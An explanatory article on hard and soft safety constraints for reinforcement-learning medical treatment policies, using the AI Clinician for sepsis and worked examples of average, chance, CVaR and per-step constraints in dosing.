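# Hard and soft safety constraints on learned medical treatment policies

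## What is a learned treatment policy, and why does it need safety constraints?

A learned treatment policy is a rule that a computer derives from data for choosing a treatment or dose based on a patient's current condition. Most such policies come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions in which each choice affects the next and the result may appear only weeks later. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) surveys its uses in chronic disease, intensive care and diagnosis. A safety constraint is a limit on what the policy may recommend, such as a maximum dose or a forbidden drug, or on what may happen to the patient as a result, such as how far blood pressure may drop.

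Much of the research concerns sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little fluid or vasopressor can leave the organs short of blood. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that excess fluid collects in the tissues and can also cause organs to fail. Because doctors still disagree, after decades of trials, about how much fluid a given patient needs and when to start a vasopressor, hospitals hold records of thousands of similar patients who received different doses. A computer can search these records for the doses associated with survival.

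### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy is the AI Clinician, presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III, a research database from a Boston teaching hospital. Its design shows what the basic terms of reinforcement learning mean in practice.

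The team divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, including age, blood pressure, urine output and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then sorted the blocks into 750 groups. Each group is a *state*, the summary of the patient that the policy uses to make its next decision. Two patients in the same state get the same recommendation, even if they differ in other ways.

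An *action* is one of the treatments the policy can choose. The team defined five levels each for fluids and vasopressors, one for no dose and four bands that hold equal shares of the doses in the records. This gives 25 combinations. The top bands start at 530 mL of fluid per four hours and 0.45 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram of body weight per minute, and have no upper limit. The system recommends the median dose of a band.

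*Transition probabilities* give the chance, for each state and action, that the patient will be in each other state four hours later. The team estimated them by counting. If doctors gave a certain combination 40 times in a certain state, and 10 of those patients moved to one particular worse state, the estimate for that move is 0.25. The model is a *Markov decision process*, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the states and actions before them.

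The *reward* is the number that training maximises. In the AI Clinician it is +100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive after 90 days, −100 if the patient had died, and zero at every step before that. A *discount factor* γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less, so that the total for one patient, the return, is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A typical patient has about 14 blocks, so survival is worth 100 × 0.99¹³, or about 88, at the first decision. When γ is below 1, a late death counts for a little less than an early one. For this reason, *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024), which turned the AI Clinician's model into a public test environment for algorithms, set γ to 1. With a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, the average return is then the share of patients who survive.

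A *policy* assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The *value* of a state under a policy is the average return from that state onward. The AI Clinician scores survival as +100 and death as −100, so if we ignore discounting, a value of 60 means that 80% of patients survive (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100). Training starts from an arbitrary policy, computes the value of every state under it, assigns each state the action with the highest expected value, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

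Komorowski and colleagues tested the learned policy on records from 128 other hospitals. They estimated its value at 84.5 and that of the doctors' own decisions at 56.9. The policy gave less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had, and mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. This mortality pattern is weak evidence for the policy, because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy of random doses and for a policy of never treating anyone. No patient received a dose on the system's advice. Replying to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) described the system as a proof of concept, nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

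In games and robotics, reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Letting a half-trained policy try doses on septic patients could kill them, so medical policies come from *offline* reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded decisions and outcomes. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records made under one policy to estimate how another would have performed. In medicine, the records show the doctors' decisions rather than the computer's, so many methods rely on the cases where the two happen to agree.

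### Why a survival reward does not rule out a dangerous dose

About fourteen treatment decisions share a single reward, given at the end. Suppose a patient receives far too much vasopressor in the second block, the nurses notice, and the patient recovers. The record earns +100, the same as if care had been perfect throughout. Only a comparison across many similar patients could show that the dose was a mistake.

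In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the AI Clinician's method on 5,366 patients, using one-hour blocks, and plotted one patient's course. For much of the time between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure (the average pressure over a heartbeat) was below the usual target of 65 mmHg, and their policy recommended no treatment. They attributed this partly to the reward, which has no term for blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model and a single, unusual case, since the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. One such plot cannot show what the AI Clinician would do, but a reward of plus or minus 100 at 90 days does not rule out a policy that leaves low blood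 pressure untreated.

The data are also sparse. The 750 states and 25 actions form 18,750 pairs, and 17,083 admissions of about 14 blocks each supply some 240,000 decisions. That averages about 13 decisions per pair, but doctors do not spread their doses evenly, so some pairs have fewer. Komorowski and colleagues therefore barred the policy from treatments that doctors had rarely given in a state. They present this as a safety measure and report that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, doctors had chosen it at most 5% of the time. Excluding rare doses does not ensure that a common dose suits a particular patient.

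Without enough records, the estimates can lead to recommendations that any doctor would recognize as wrong. When Gottesman and colleagues trained their own sepsis policies, the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. Hardly any had gone untreated, so there were no bad outcomes to lower the estimated value of doing nothing. The simulator of Choudhary and colleagues has a related problem. Where the records contain too few uses of a dose in a given state (the threshold is 20), the simulator substitutes the average effect of the doses that doctors did use there, so a reckless dose does no more harm than an ordinary one. In the simulator, 78% of patients survive when doses are picked at random, the same share as under the doctors' own pattern of dosing, compared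 with 88% under the best possible policy. These figures show that a survival score can be a poor measure of how carefully a policy chooses each dose. They are not evidence that dosing is unimportant, and Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing medical conclusions from the simulator.

Even with perfect estimates, an average can hide a serious harm. For example, suppose a policy can choose between two doses in the same state. After dose A, every patient moves to a state worth 65. After dose B, 95 patients in 100 move to a state worth 72, and the other five move to a state worth −60, in which about four in five die. With γ at 0.99, dose A is worth 0.99 × 65 = 64.35 and dose B is worth 0.99 × (0.95 × 72 − 0.05 × 60) = 64.75, so training selects dose B.

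B's slightly higher survival could justify that choice if the numbers were right, but hospital records are far too imprecise to support a margin of 0.4. The effect of rarer harms on overall survival is too small to detect. If a dangerous dose reaches one patient in 1,000 and cuts that patient's chance of survival from 80% to 40%, overall survival falls by 0.04 percentage points. When Komorowski and colleagues ran their model on simulated batches of 2,500 patients, predicted mortality had a standard deviation of 0.86 points between batches, about twenty times as much.

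Komorowski and colleagues decided against rewarding short-term goals such as good blood pressure, a form of *reward shaping*. In their reply, they argue that treating patients to improve short-term measures, such as urine output or oxygen levels, can worsen long-term survival, and that doctors still do not know which blood pressure is best. Leaving survival out of the reward is no safer. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained policies for sedatives and painkillers on 47,144 intensive-care stays, some to reduce pain alone and others to reduce both pain and deaths within 30 days of discharge. They concluded that counting the later deaths could be critical for learning safer policies. A constraint can avoid part of this problem, because survival can stay the reward while a separate limit governs the dose or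 the blood pressure.

Some researchers measure safety separately from reward when they test a policy. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports how much the policy's recommended doses differ from the doctors' doses, and how well the two agree on extremes such as no treatment or very high doses of both drugs. These measures show how closely a policy resembles doctors, but a policy can resemble them closely and still break a rule that they would all accept.

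A learned policy's recommendations need to be safe before a doctor sees them, because they can change what the doctor prescribes. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for written sepsis cases. When doctors saw the AI Clinician's suggestion, their prescriptions differed from those of doctors who saw none by an average of 90 mL of fluid per hour and 0.05 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute. Because the cases were written, the study did not measure whether these differences would harm patients.

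### Kinds of clinical rule

Some clinical rules are stricter than others. A *hard constraint* is a limit that no single decision or patient trajectory may break. A *soft constraint* discourages breaches but allows them, and the designer may express it as a penalty, a preference or a lower-priority goal.

| Type of rule | Example | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute contraindication | No penicillin after a severe allergic reaction to it | Hard |
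| Maximum single dose | No more than 1 g of paracetamol at a time for an adult | Hard |
| Maximum cumulative dose | No more than 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours | Hard |
| Bound on a physiological value | Mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg | Hard in its wording, often softer in practice |
| Guideline target with exceptions | At least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram before vasopressors | Soft |
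| Patient or clinician preference | Changes of vasopressor dose in small steps | Soft |

The first three rules concern the treatment itself, which the policy controls, so a computer can check them before a recommendation reaches anyone. Checking the cumulative limit requires a running total, because five 1 g doses in a day each stay within the single-dose limit but together exceed the daily one. Even for these rules, whether a constraint should be hard depends on how accurate the patient's record is. Many patients whose notes list a penicillin allergy turn out not to have one when tested, and a ban that no one can lift may deny them the best antibiotic.

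The policy controls blood pressure only indirectly, through the drugs. Some patients stay below 65 mmHg at any dose, so no policy can guarantee that the pressure rule is always met, and a designer may have to require only that it be met with a stated probability or on average. A hard floor on pressure can also conflict with a hard ceiling on dose. If the pressure is at 60 and the vasopressor is already at its maximum, no permitted action restores the pressure, so someone has to decide in advance which rule to relax.

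Doctors also dispute the 65 mmHg target. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) calls it traditional and adds that a single target for all septic patients increasingly looks inappropriate. Komorowski and colleagues cite randomised trials that found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets. Making 65 a hard floor would impose an answer to a question the trials have left open, and would raise the vasopressor dose in patients who might do well at 60.

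The fluid target of 30 mL per kilogram, or 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient, shows why guidelines need exceptions. Habli and colleagues describe a patient who clearly has too much fluid to any clinician at the bedside. The electronic record, which misses fluid lost through the skin and breath, suggests that the patient needs more. A soft constraint lets the doctor or the policy depart from the target if something in the data marks the patient as an exception.

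A preference can turn out to be a safety constraint. Habli and colleagues note that because the AI Clinician's model ignores earlier states, it could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose, against usual practice. A doctor may dislike such changes as a matter of style or fear that the patient's blood pressure will collapse. The AI Clinician's developers later retrained it with safety in mind. A patient's wishes can be even more binding. A preference for lighter sedation can be weighed against other goals, but an adult's informed refusal of a blood transfusion is a hard constraint in any hospital that respects consent. The AI Clinician could not represent that refusal because its 25 actions group blood products with all other intravenous fluids.

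## What is the difference between a limit kept on average and one kept every time?

Suppose a hospital allows an insulin policy to cause an average of 0.1 episodes of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, per patient. If the policy treats 1,000 patients and 100 of them have one episode each, it exactly meets the limit. It also meets the limit if ten patients have ten episodes each and the other 990 have none. But ten episodes in one patient are more dangerous than one episode in each of ten patients, because repeated episodes dull the warning symptoms, such as sweating and trembling, that prompt people to eat. A rule that no patient may have more than one episode would allow the first outcome but not the second.

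### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model for adding limits to a sequence of decisions is the constrained Markov decision process. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) sets out the theory for a single controller with several objectives, such as high throughput and short delays. The controller optimises one objective and keeps the others within stated bounds.

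The model has the same states, actions, transition probabilities and reward as an ordinary Markov decision process. It adds a *cost*, a separate number $c_t$ that records how unsafe decision $t$ or its result is. In the insulin example, the cost is 1 for each episode of hypoglycaemia and 0 otherwise. With reward $r_t$, discount factor $\gamma$ and cost limit $d$, the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

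$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the patients who might arrive and all the ways their illness might go under the policy. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the model with any number of costs, each with its own limit, so one policy can have separate limits on hypoglycaemia, total insulin and deaths.

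Altman proved that with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy depends only on the present state, but it may have to choose actions at random. For example, suppose a strong dose controls blood sugar better but causes 0.25 episodes per patient, while a weak dose causes 0.05. If the average must not exceed 0.1, the best policy gives the strong dose to a random quarter of patients, because 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.1. Two identical patients can then get different doses by chance, which a doctor would find hard to explain to them.

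### Four forms of constraint

A designer can limit quantities other than expected total cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common formulations. The four below are enough for most clinical rules. In all of them, $C = c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_{T-1}$ is the undiscounted total cost over one patient's $T$ decisions.

An *average constraint* limits the mean of $C$ over many patients:

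$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

A *chance constraint* limits the share of patients whose total goes over $d$:

$$\mathbb{P}(C > d) \le \delta$$

When $\delta$ is 0.05, at least 95 patients in 100 must stay within the limit, and the constraint does not restrict how far the other five can exceed it.

A designer can also require every patient's total to stay within the limit, with probability one, or "almost surely" in the language of probability theory:

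$$\mathbb{P}(C \le d) = 1$$

The maximum of 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours has this form, with the grams in each dose as the cost.

Finally, a *bound at every step* applies to each decision separately:

$$\mathbb{P}(c_t \le \xi) = 1 \quad \text{for every } t$$

A limit on every patient's total and a limit at every step are both hard constraints. The 1 g limit on a single dose of paracetamol is an example of a limit at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give dose limits in drug treatment and radiotherapy as the typical medical case.

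A rule that each decision must be safe with 99% probability is weaker than a rule that each patient must be safe with 99% probability. A typical patient in the AI Clinician's data has about 14 decisions. If each decision has an independent 1% risk of being unsafe, the chance that all 14 are safe is 0.99¹⁴, or about 87%, so about 13 patients in 100 have at least one unsafe decision. Wachi and colleagues use the term *joint* chance constraint for a limit on the probability of any unsafe state during the whole course of treatment.

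A rule can also apply at every step and still limit only the average. One of the seven formulations requires $\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le \xi_t$ at each decision, where $c_t$ is the cost and $\xi_t$ is the limit for that decision. If the cost is the dose and the limit is 10 units, a policy can give 2 units to each of nine patients and 80 units to the tenth and still meet the limit, since the average is 9.8.

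### Conditional value at risk

A chance constraint does not distinguish between a patient who goes slightly over the limit and one who goes far over it. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, compare two measures of the bad end of a distribution, which statisticians call its tail. The *value at risk* at level $\alpha$ is the smallest number $z$ such that at least a share $\alpha$ of patients have a total cost of $z$ or less:

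$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{z : \mathbb{P}(C \le z) \ge \alpha\}$$

A limit on the value at risk is another way to write a chance constraint. If the value at risk at level 0.95 is at most $d$, then no more than 5% of patients exceed $d$.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost among the worst cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu \Big\{ \nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big] \Big\}$$

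The formula starts from a threshold $\nu$, takes the average amount by which patients exceed it, and divides by the share of patients in the tail. The minimum occurs when $\nu$ equals the value at risk. At level 0.95 the result is the average over the worst 5% of patients. (Chow and colleagues describe the tail in words as the worst $\alpha$ share, but by their formula it is the worst $1-\alpha$.)

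When ten patients have ten episodes each, the value at risk at level 0.95 is 0, because 99% of patients have no episodes. With $\nu = 0$, the formula gives 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. This is the average number of episodes among the worst 5%, 50 patients who have 100 episodes between them. The table compares the two outcomes on several measures.

| Measure, for 1,000 patients | 100 patients with one episode each | 10 patients with ten episodes each |
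|---|---|---|
| Average episodes per patient | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of patients with any episode | 10% | 1% |
| Value at risk at level 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| Average in the worst 10% (CVaR at 0.90) | 1 | 1 |
| Average in the worst 5% (CVaR at 0.95) | 1 | 2 |
| Average in the worst 1% (CVaR at 0.99) | 1 | 10 |
| Most episodes in any patient | 1 | 10 |

Suppose 1,000 patients have 100 episodes in total, either one each in 100 patients or ten each in ten patients. A chance constraint that allows 5% of patients to have an episode would reject the first outcome and accept the second, the opposite of what most doctors would want. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst-affected patients, distinguishes the two outcomes only if the tail is narrow enough. Over the worst 10%, both average one episode per patient, because in the second outcome the ten patients with repeated episodes are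 averaged with 90 who had none.

CVaR comes from finance. In *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), Rockafellar and Uryasev developed a way to minimise it for investment portfolios and noted that the technique also works elsewhere. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), they add that CVaR is *coherent*, which means, among other things, that the risk of two things together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk lacks this property, which matters in medicine. Suppose two drugs each cause a serious reaction in 4% of patients, independently. Each drug alone passes a chance constraint of 5%, with a value at risk of 0. A patient who takes both has a 7.8% chance of at least one reaction, so the combination has a value at risk of 1 and fails the constraint, which a designer who checks drugs one at a time would miss.

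### Which forms imply which

If every patient's total is at most $d$, then the average and the CVaR at any level are also at most $d$, and the share of patients above $d$ is zero. A bound on every total therefore implies the average, CVaR and chance constraints with the same limit.

A CVaR constraint implies two of the weaker constraints. CVaR is the average over the worst cases, which is at least as high as the average over everyone, so a CVaR of at most $d$ keeps the overall average within $d$. CVaR is also at least as high as the value at risk, so at most a share $1-\alpha$ of patients exceed $d$. The constraint does not limit how far the worst individual can exceed $d$.

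Neither the average constraint nor the chance constraint implies the other. If 100 of 1,000 patients have one episode each, the average meets the limit of 0.1 per patient, but 10% of patients are affected, which breaks a rule that at most 5% may have an episode. If ten of the 1,000 have 50 episodes each and the rest have none, only 1% are affected, but the average is 0.5, five times the limit.

An average constraint does give some protection to individuals. Because costs are never negative, Markov's inequality applies:

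$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge k) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{k}$$

If patients average 0.1 episodes each, at most 10% can have one or more episodes, and at most 1% can have ten or more. The two outcomes in the table reach these bounds, so each affects as many patients as the average limit allows for that number of episodes.

Wachi and colleagues use the case $k = 1$, where keeping the expected number of unsafe steps to at most $\delta$ guarantees that the probability of any unsafe step is also at most $\delta$. Because a joint chance constraint is hard to optimise directly, a designer can impose this average constraint instead and still meet the original one. However, the average constraint can be far too cautious. In the example of ten patients with ten episodes each, the expected number of episodes per patient is 0.1, while the probability that a patient has any episode is only 0.01.

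If an episode ends at the first damage, the expected damage equals the probability of damage, as Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) show in *Assured RL*. An average limit of 0.01 deaths per patient is thus a 1% limit on the risk of death. This holds only without discounting. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a death at the fourteenth decision counts as 0.88 of a death, so if every death came that late, a 1% limit would allow a true risk of 1.14%.

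A limit of zero on the average cost is also a hard constraint. Costs cannot be negative, so their average can be zero only if the probability of a positive cost is zero.

If each of $T$ decisions adds at most $\xi$ to a total, the total is at most $T\xi$. A fixed limit that keeps paracetamol within 4 g over six possible doses would have to be 0.67 g per dose, which rules out the ordinary 1 g dose. A limit that shrinks as the patient uses up the allowance permits 1 g doses while at least 1 g remains. Wachi and colleagues prove that keeping the total within $d$ is equivalent to keeping each addition within whatever remains of $d$ at that moment. Methods for tracking a cumulative dose also rely on this idea.

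A limit on the final total is equivalent to a limit on the running total only if the total can never fall. Fluid balance can fall, because urine and dialysis remove fluid. A patient who gains five litres on Monday and loses four by Thursday ends one litre up, which is within a two-litre limit, but has spent three days dangerously overloaded. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, lists *anytime* constraints as a separate kind, which require the running total to stay within its limit throughout treatment.

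### A two-action example

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares an average limit with a strict one in a model that has one state and two actions. The action "left" earns a reward of 1, does one unit of damage and returns to the same state. The action "right" ends the episode with no reward. In a medical equivalent, "left" would mean giving another cycle of a chemotherapy drug such as doxorubicin, which harms the heart a little more with each cycle, and "right" would mean stopping.

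Suppose the average damage may not exceed 5. A policy that uses only the current state has no count of past cycles, so it must choose left with the same probability $p$ every time. The chance of exactly $n$ cycles is $p^n(1-p)$, and the average number is $p/(1-p)$. This average equals 5 when $p = 5/6$, so the best policy of this kind stops with probability $1/6$ before every cycle.

The results vary widely from one patient to the next. A patient must receive at least six cycles to exceed 5 units of damage, which happens with probability (5/6)⁶, or about 33%. The chance of exceeding 10 units is (5/6)¹¹, or about 13%. Because each roll is independent, patients who reach an eleventh cycle receive five more on average, so this 13% suffer an average of 16 units. One patient in six stops before the first cycle and gets no treatment.

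If instead no patient's damage may exceed 5, the best policy gives everyone five cycles and then stops. It earns a reward of 5 per patient, the same as the average return from the die. The strict limit does not reduce the average reward here because every unit of damage brings the same benefit.

The five-cycle policy also satisfies the average limit, and it has the same average damage and reward as the policy that uses the die. The average limit therefore gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Designers arrive at the die because they usually search only among policies that depend on the current state. This restriction loses no reward under an average limit, but it can lose all of it under a strict one. Any $p$ above zero leaves some chance of a sixth cycle, so the only strictly safe policy without memory is to stop at once, which earns zero reward. Castellano and colleagues solve this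 by adding the remaining damage allowance to the state.

In a second version, each cycle has a 0.6 probability of causing one unit of damage. The strict policy continues until the fifth unit, so every patient gets at least five cycles and the average is 5/0.6, or about 8.3. The randomised policy also averages 8.3 cycles, but it gives 11% of patients no cycles.

### Averages over time, patients and chance

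The expected total cost combines three kinds of average, and each of them can conceal a different harm.

Averaging over time lets good hours make up for bad ones. A patient whose mean arterial pressure is 70 mmHg for 23 hours and 40 mmHg for one hour has a daily average of 68.75, above the usual target of 65, but the hour at 40 could injure the kidneys. Defining the cost as the number of hours below 65 prevents the good hours from canceling the bad one. Chow and colleagues leave discounting out of their chance constraints, arguing that future threats often matter as much as the present one.

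Two patients who start in the same state under the same policy can have different outcomes, because their bodies respond differently or because the policy chooses treatments at random. An average constraint measured at admission allows a high risk on an unlucky path if the other paths are safe enough. Suppose 20% of patients deteriorate and then receive a rescue treatment that causes an average of 0.5 serious complications per patient. If nobody else has any, the average at admission is 0.1, which meets a limit of 0.1. For patients who have already deteriorated, the average is 0.5, so a doctor who applied the same limit at that point would have to reject the rescue treatment.

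Most reinforcement learning relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from whatever state the patient has reached. The operations research paper *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that when a constraint limits how often an event happens on average, the only optimal policy can break this principle. Constraints that must hold in every individual course of treatment do not cause this problem.

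Averaging over patients can hide harm to a subgroup. Kidney failure slows the removal of insulin from the body, so an ordinary dose acts for longer and is more likely to cause hypoglycaemia. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients have kidney failure and suffer 1.05 episodes each on average, while the other 950 have 0.05. The total is 52.5 + 47.5 = 100 episodes, or 0.1 per patient, so the policy meets its limit even though the patients with kidney failure have 21 times the risk of the others. If strong doses improve blood sugar control in everyone else, training does not push the policy to correct this. Training may even increase the harm, because each episode prevented in the large group allows another in the small group under the same limit.

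Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, saw this happen in a simulation. They trained policies to balance a double pendulum, a rod with a second rod hinged to its end, under a limit on total safety cost. They designed the task so that better performance meant more risk. Policies trained with two standard methods for average constraints favoured performance from some starting positions and safety from others. The average cost stayed within the limit, but individual costs varied widely, and some runs looked much like those of a policy with no safety limit. The simulated physics had no randomness, so chance during a run could not explain the pattern. Patients are very different from pendulums, but a hospital with a mixture of cases would allow the same trade between easy and difficult starting points.

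The simplest protection is a separate average constraint for each group that doctors know to be vulnerable. With a limit of 0.1 for patients with kidney failure, those 50 patients could have at most five episodes in total, instead of 52.5. A constrained Markov decision process can easily include such limits because it allows several costs. However, the designer has to know which groups to name and have enough records from each to check its limit. A bound on every patient's total also protects groups that nobody thought to name.

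### When each form is appropriate

Average constraints suit side effects that are mild, reversible and impossible to eliminate, such as nausea from chemotherapy. If every effective treatment causes nausea in some patients, banning nausea would rule out all of them. A limit on its average frequency allows treatment but still excludes needlessly harsh regimens.

Average constraints are also the easiest form to optimise. Kushwaha and colleagues describe how to turn the problem into a linear program, a standard type of optimisation that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are how often the policy uses each action in each state, and the total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. The AI Clinician would need 18,750 unknowns, and each limit would add one constraint to the program. Larger problems need other training algorithms, many of which subtract a weighted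 cost from the reward and adjust the weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, until the average cost falls within the limit. According to McMahan, most research deals with average constraints, and several of the other forms still have long-standing open problems. When a medical study uses an average constraint, its designers may therefore have chosen it for convenience, which is a reason for caution.

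A chance constraint suits an event that either happens or does not, such as death or cardiac arrest, when no treatment reduces the risk to zero. CVaR is better when severity varies, as with repeated hypoglycaemia or the volume of blood lost. Kushwaha and colleagues recommend it for rare but severe treatment outcomes. Both usually lack the linear structure that makes average constraints convenient, and Chow and colleagues have to add the running cost to the state before they can solve either.

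Hard constraints are for harm that no later benefit can repair. If a drug can cause permanent deafness above a certain total dose, giving other patients less than the maximum does not help a patient who has gone deaf. The policy can always stay within such a limit by withholding the drug, though that may also cause harm.

As with the floor on blood pressure, a strict limit on blood sugar may be impossible to keep. Suppose every useful insulin regimen carries a 0.1% risk of severe hypoglycaemia each day. Over a year, the chance of at least one episode is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. A rule that no patient may ever have an episode would exclude all of these regimens and leave only giving no insulin, which is fatal in type 1 diabetes. Even a limit of 5% a year would require a daily risk of no more than 0.014%.

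A hard constraint gives no basis for choosing between policies when none of them can satisfy it. In *Assured RL*, Castellano and colleagues assign a value of minus infinity to any policy that has any chance of a breach, however small. If every policy has some chance, careful and reckless policies receive the same score. The designer then has to raise the limit, accept a stated probability of breaking it, or apply the hard constraint to the dose instead of the blood sugar.

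Even when strict limits are attainable, they can reduce the benefit of treatment. Wachi and colleagues note that policies under probability-one constraints usually earn less reward than policies under average constraints. Sootla and colleagues found that their strict method performed best overall on the double pendulum. In a more complicated navigation task, its average performance was lower than that of the methods for average constraints, because in a few runs the policy gave up the goal to stay safe. A few other runs exceeded the safety limit anyway. The method only approximates a hard constraint because it uses a large finite penalty instead of an infinite one, and no number of successful test runs can establish a probability of exactly one. Sootla and colleagues also tried CVaR in place of the strict limit, but it failed on a simulated robot arm, and they concluded that it can leave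 a significant number of runs above the limit.

A single policy can combine several forms of constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues sketch a treatment policy with a maximum for every dose and an upper bound on the probability of death. An insulin policy could have a hard maximum for each injection, a chance constraint on severe hypoglycaemia, in which the patient needs help, and an average constraint on mild episodes that the patient can treat without help.

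## How does a clinical rule become a constraint a computer can use?

Doctors avoid sudden changes in vasopressor dose, which can disturb heart rhythm and blood pressure. Before a computer can apply this rule, someone has to decide how large a change counts as sudden, which entries in the record to use to detect it, and how much it should count against the policy. These decisions affect which treatments the policy recommends.

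### From a hazard to a threshold

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) worked through these steps for another learned sepsis policy, which also chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers first listed *hazards*, situations that could harm a patient if nobody controls them. They found six ways giving a vasopressor can go wrong: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a sudden change in dose, and a delay. They left out giving the drug too early because researchers are still studying whether earlier treatment helps.

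The team then traced each hazard back through the hospital's workflow. They listed 19 possible causes of a sudden dose change, including a kinked line, a failed pump, a nurse's calculation error and a doctor who accepts bad advice from the computer. A constraint on the policy can address only the five causes that lie in the policy's design and training, such as a crude reward or unsuitable training data.

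The resulting safety requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". To test this, the team needed a numerical threshold. Doses of norepinephrine above 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min) usually count as high, and doctors rarely go above 1.0. The team classed a change of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min between consecutive decisions as hazardous. Doctors had made a change that large for 60 of the 2,160 test patients (3%). The original policy would have done so for 756 patients (35%), and a version the team modified for safety would have done so for 170 (8%).

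The 0.75 threshold looks more arbitrary given the doses the policy can choose, which are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A drop from 0.786 to 0 exceeds the threshold and counts as hazardous. A drop from 0.786 to 0.04 is a change of 0.746, so it does not count, although the difference would hardly matter to the patient. A threshold of 0.7 would count both drops as hazardous.

### The shape of the cost

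Once there is a threshold, the designer has to decide how much each breach costs. The simplest choice is a *step* cost, which is 1 on the wrong side of the threshold and 0 on the right side. A *graded* cost rises with the size of the breach. If $m$ is the mean arterial pressure in mmHg and the threshold is 65, a linear cost for each hour is

$$c = \max(0,\; 65 - m)$$

and squaring it makes deep drops count for much more than shallow ones. Suppose one patient spends ten hours at 64 and another spends two hours at 45.

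| Cost for each hour | Ten hours at 64 mmHg | Two hours at 45 mmHg |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 10 | 2 |
| Linear | 10 | 40 |
| Squared | 10 | 800 |

Under the step cost, the first patient's course is five times worse than the second's, though most doctors would worry far more about the second. The step cost is also very sensitive to small measurement errors. A reading of 64 instead of 66 adds a full breach, but under the linear cost it adds only a twentieth of what an hour at 45 adds.

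However, graded costs need more medical knowledge. The squared cost implies that one hour at 45 does as much harm as 400 hours at 64, and nobody has evidence for that ratio. A step cost is easier for a doctor to check, and its total is the number of breaches.

Many useful costs depend on both the patient's condition and the treatment. A patient in shock may need a high vasopressor dose, and high blood pressure may have causes other than the policy. A cost for giving a high dose when blood pressure is already high identifies decisions that the policy could have made differently.

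*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) uses a step cost of this kind for sepsis. The cost is 1 when a decision breaks a rule drawn from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, the international treatment guidelines. Breaches include giving high-dose vasopressors before adequate fluids and continuing aggressive fluids after the patient has stabilised. "Adequate" and "aggressive" need numerical definitions before a computer can check them. The average cost is limited to 0.10, or one breach in every ten decisions.

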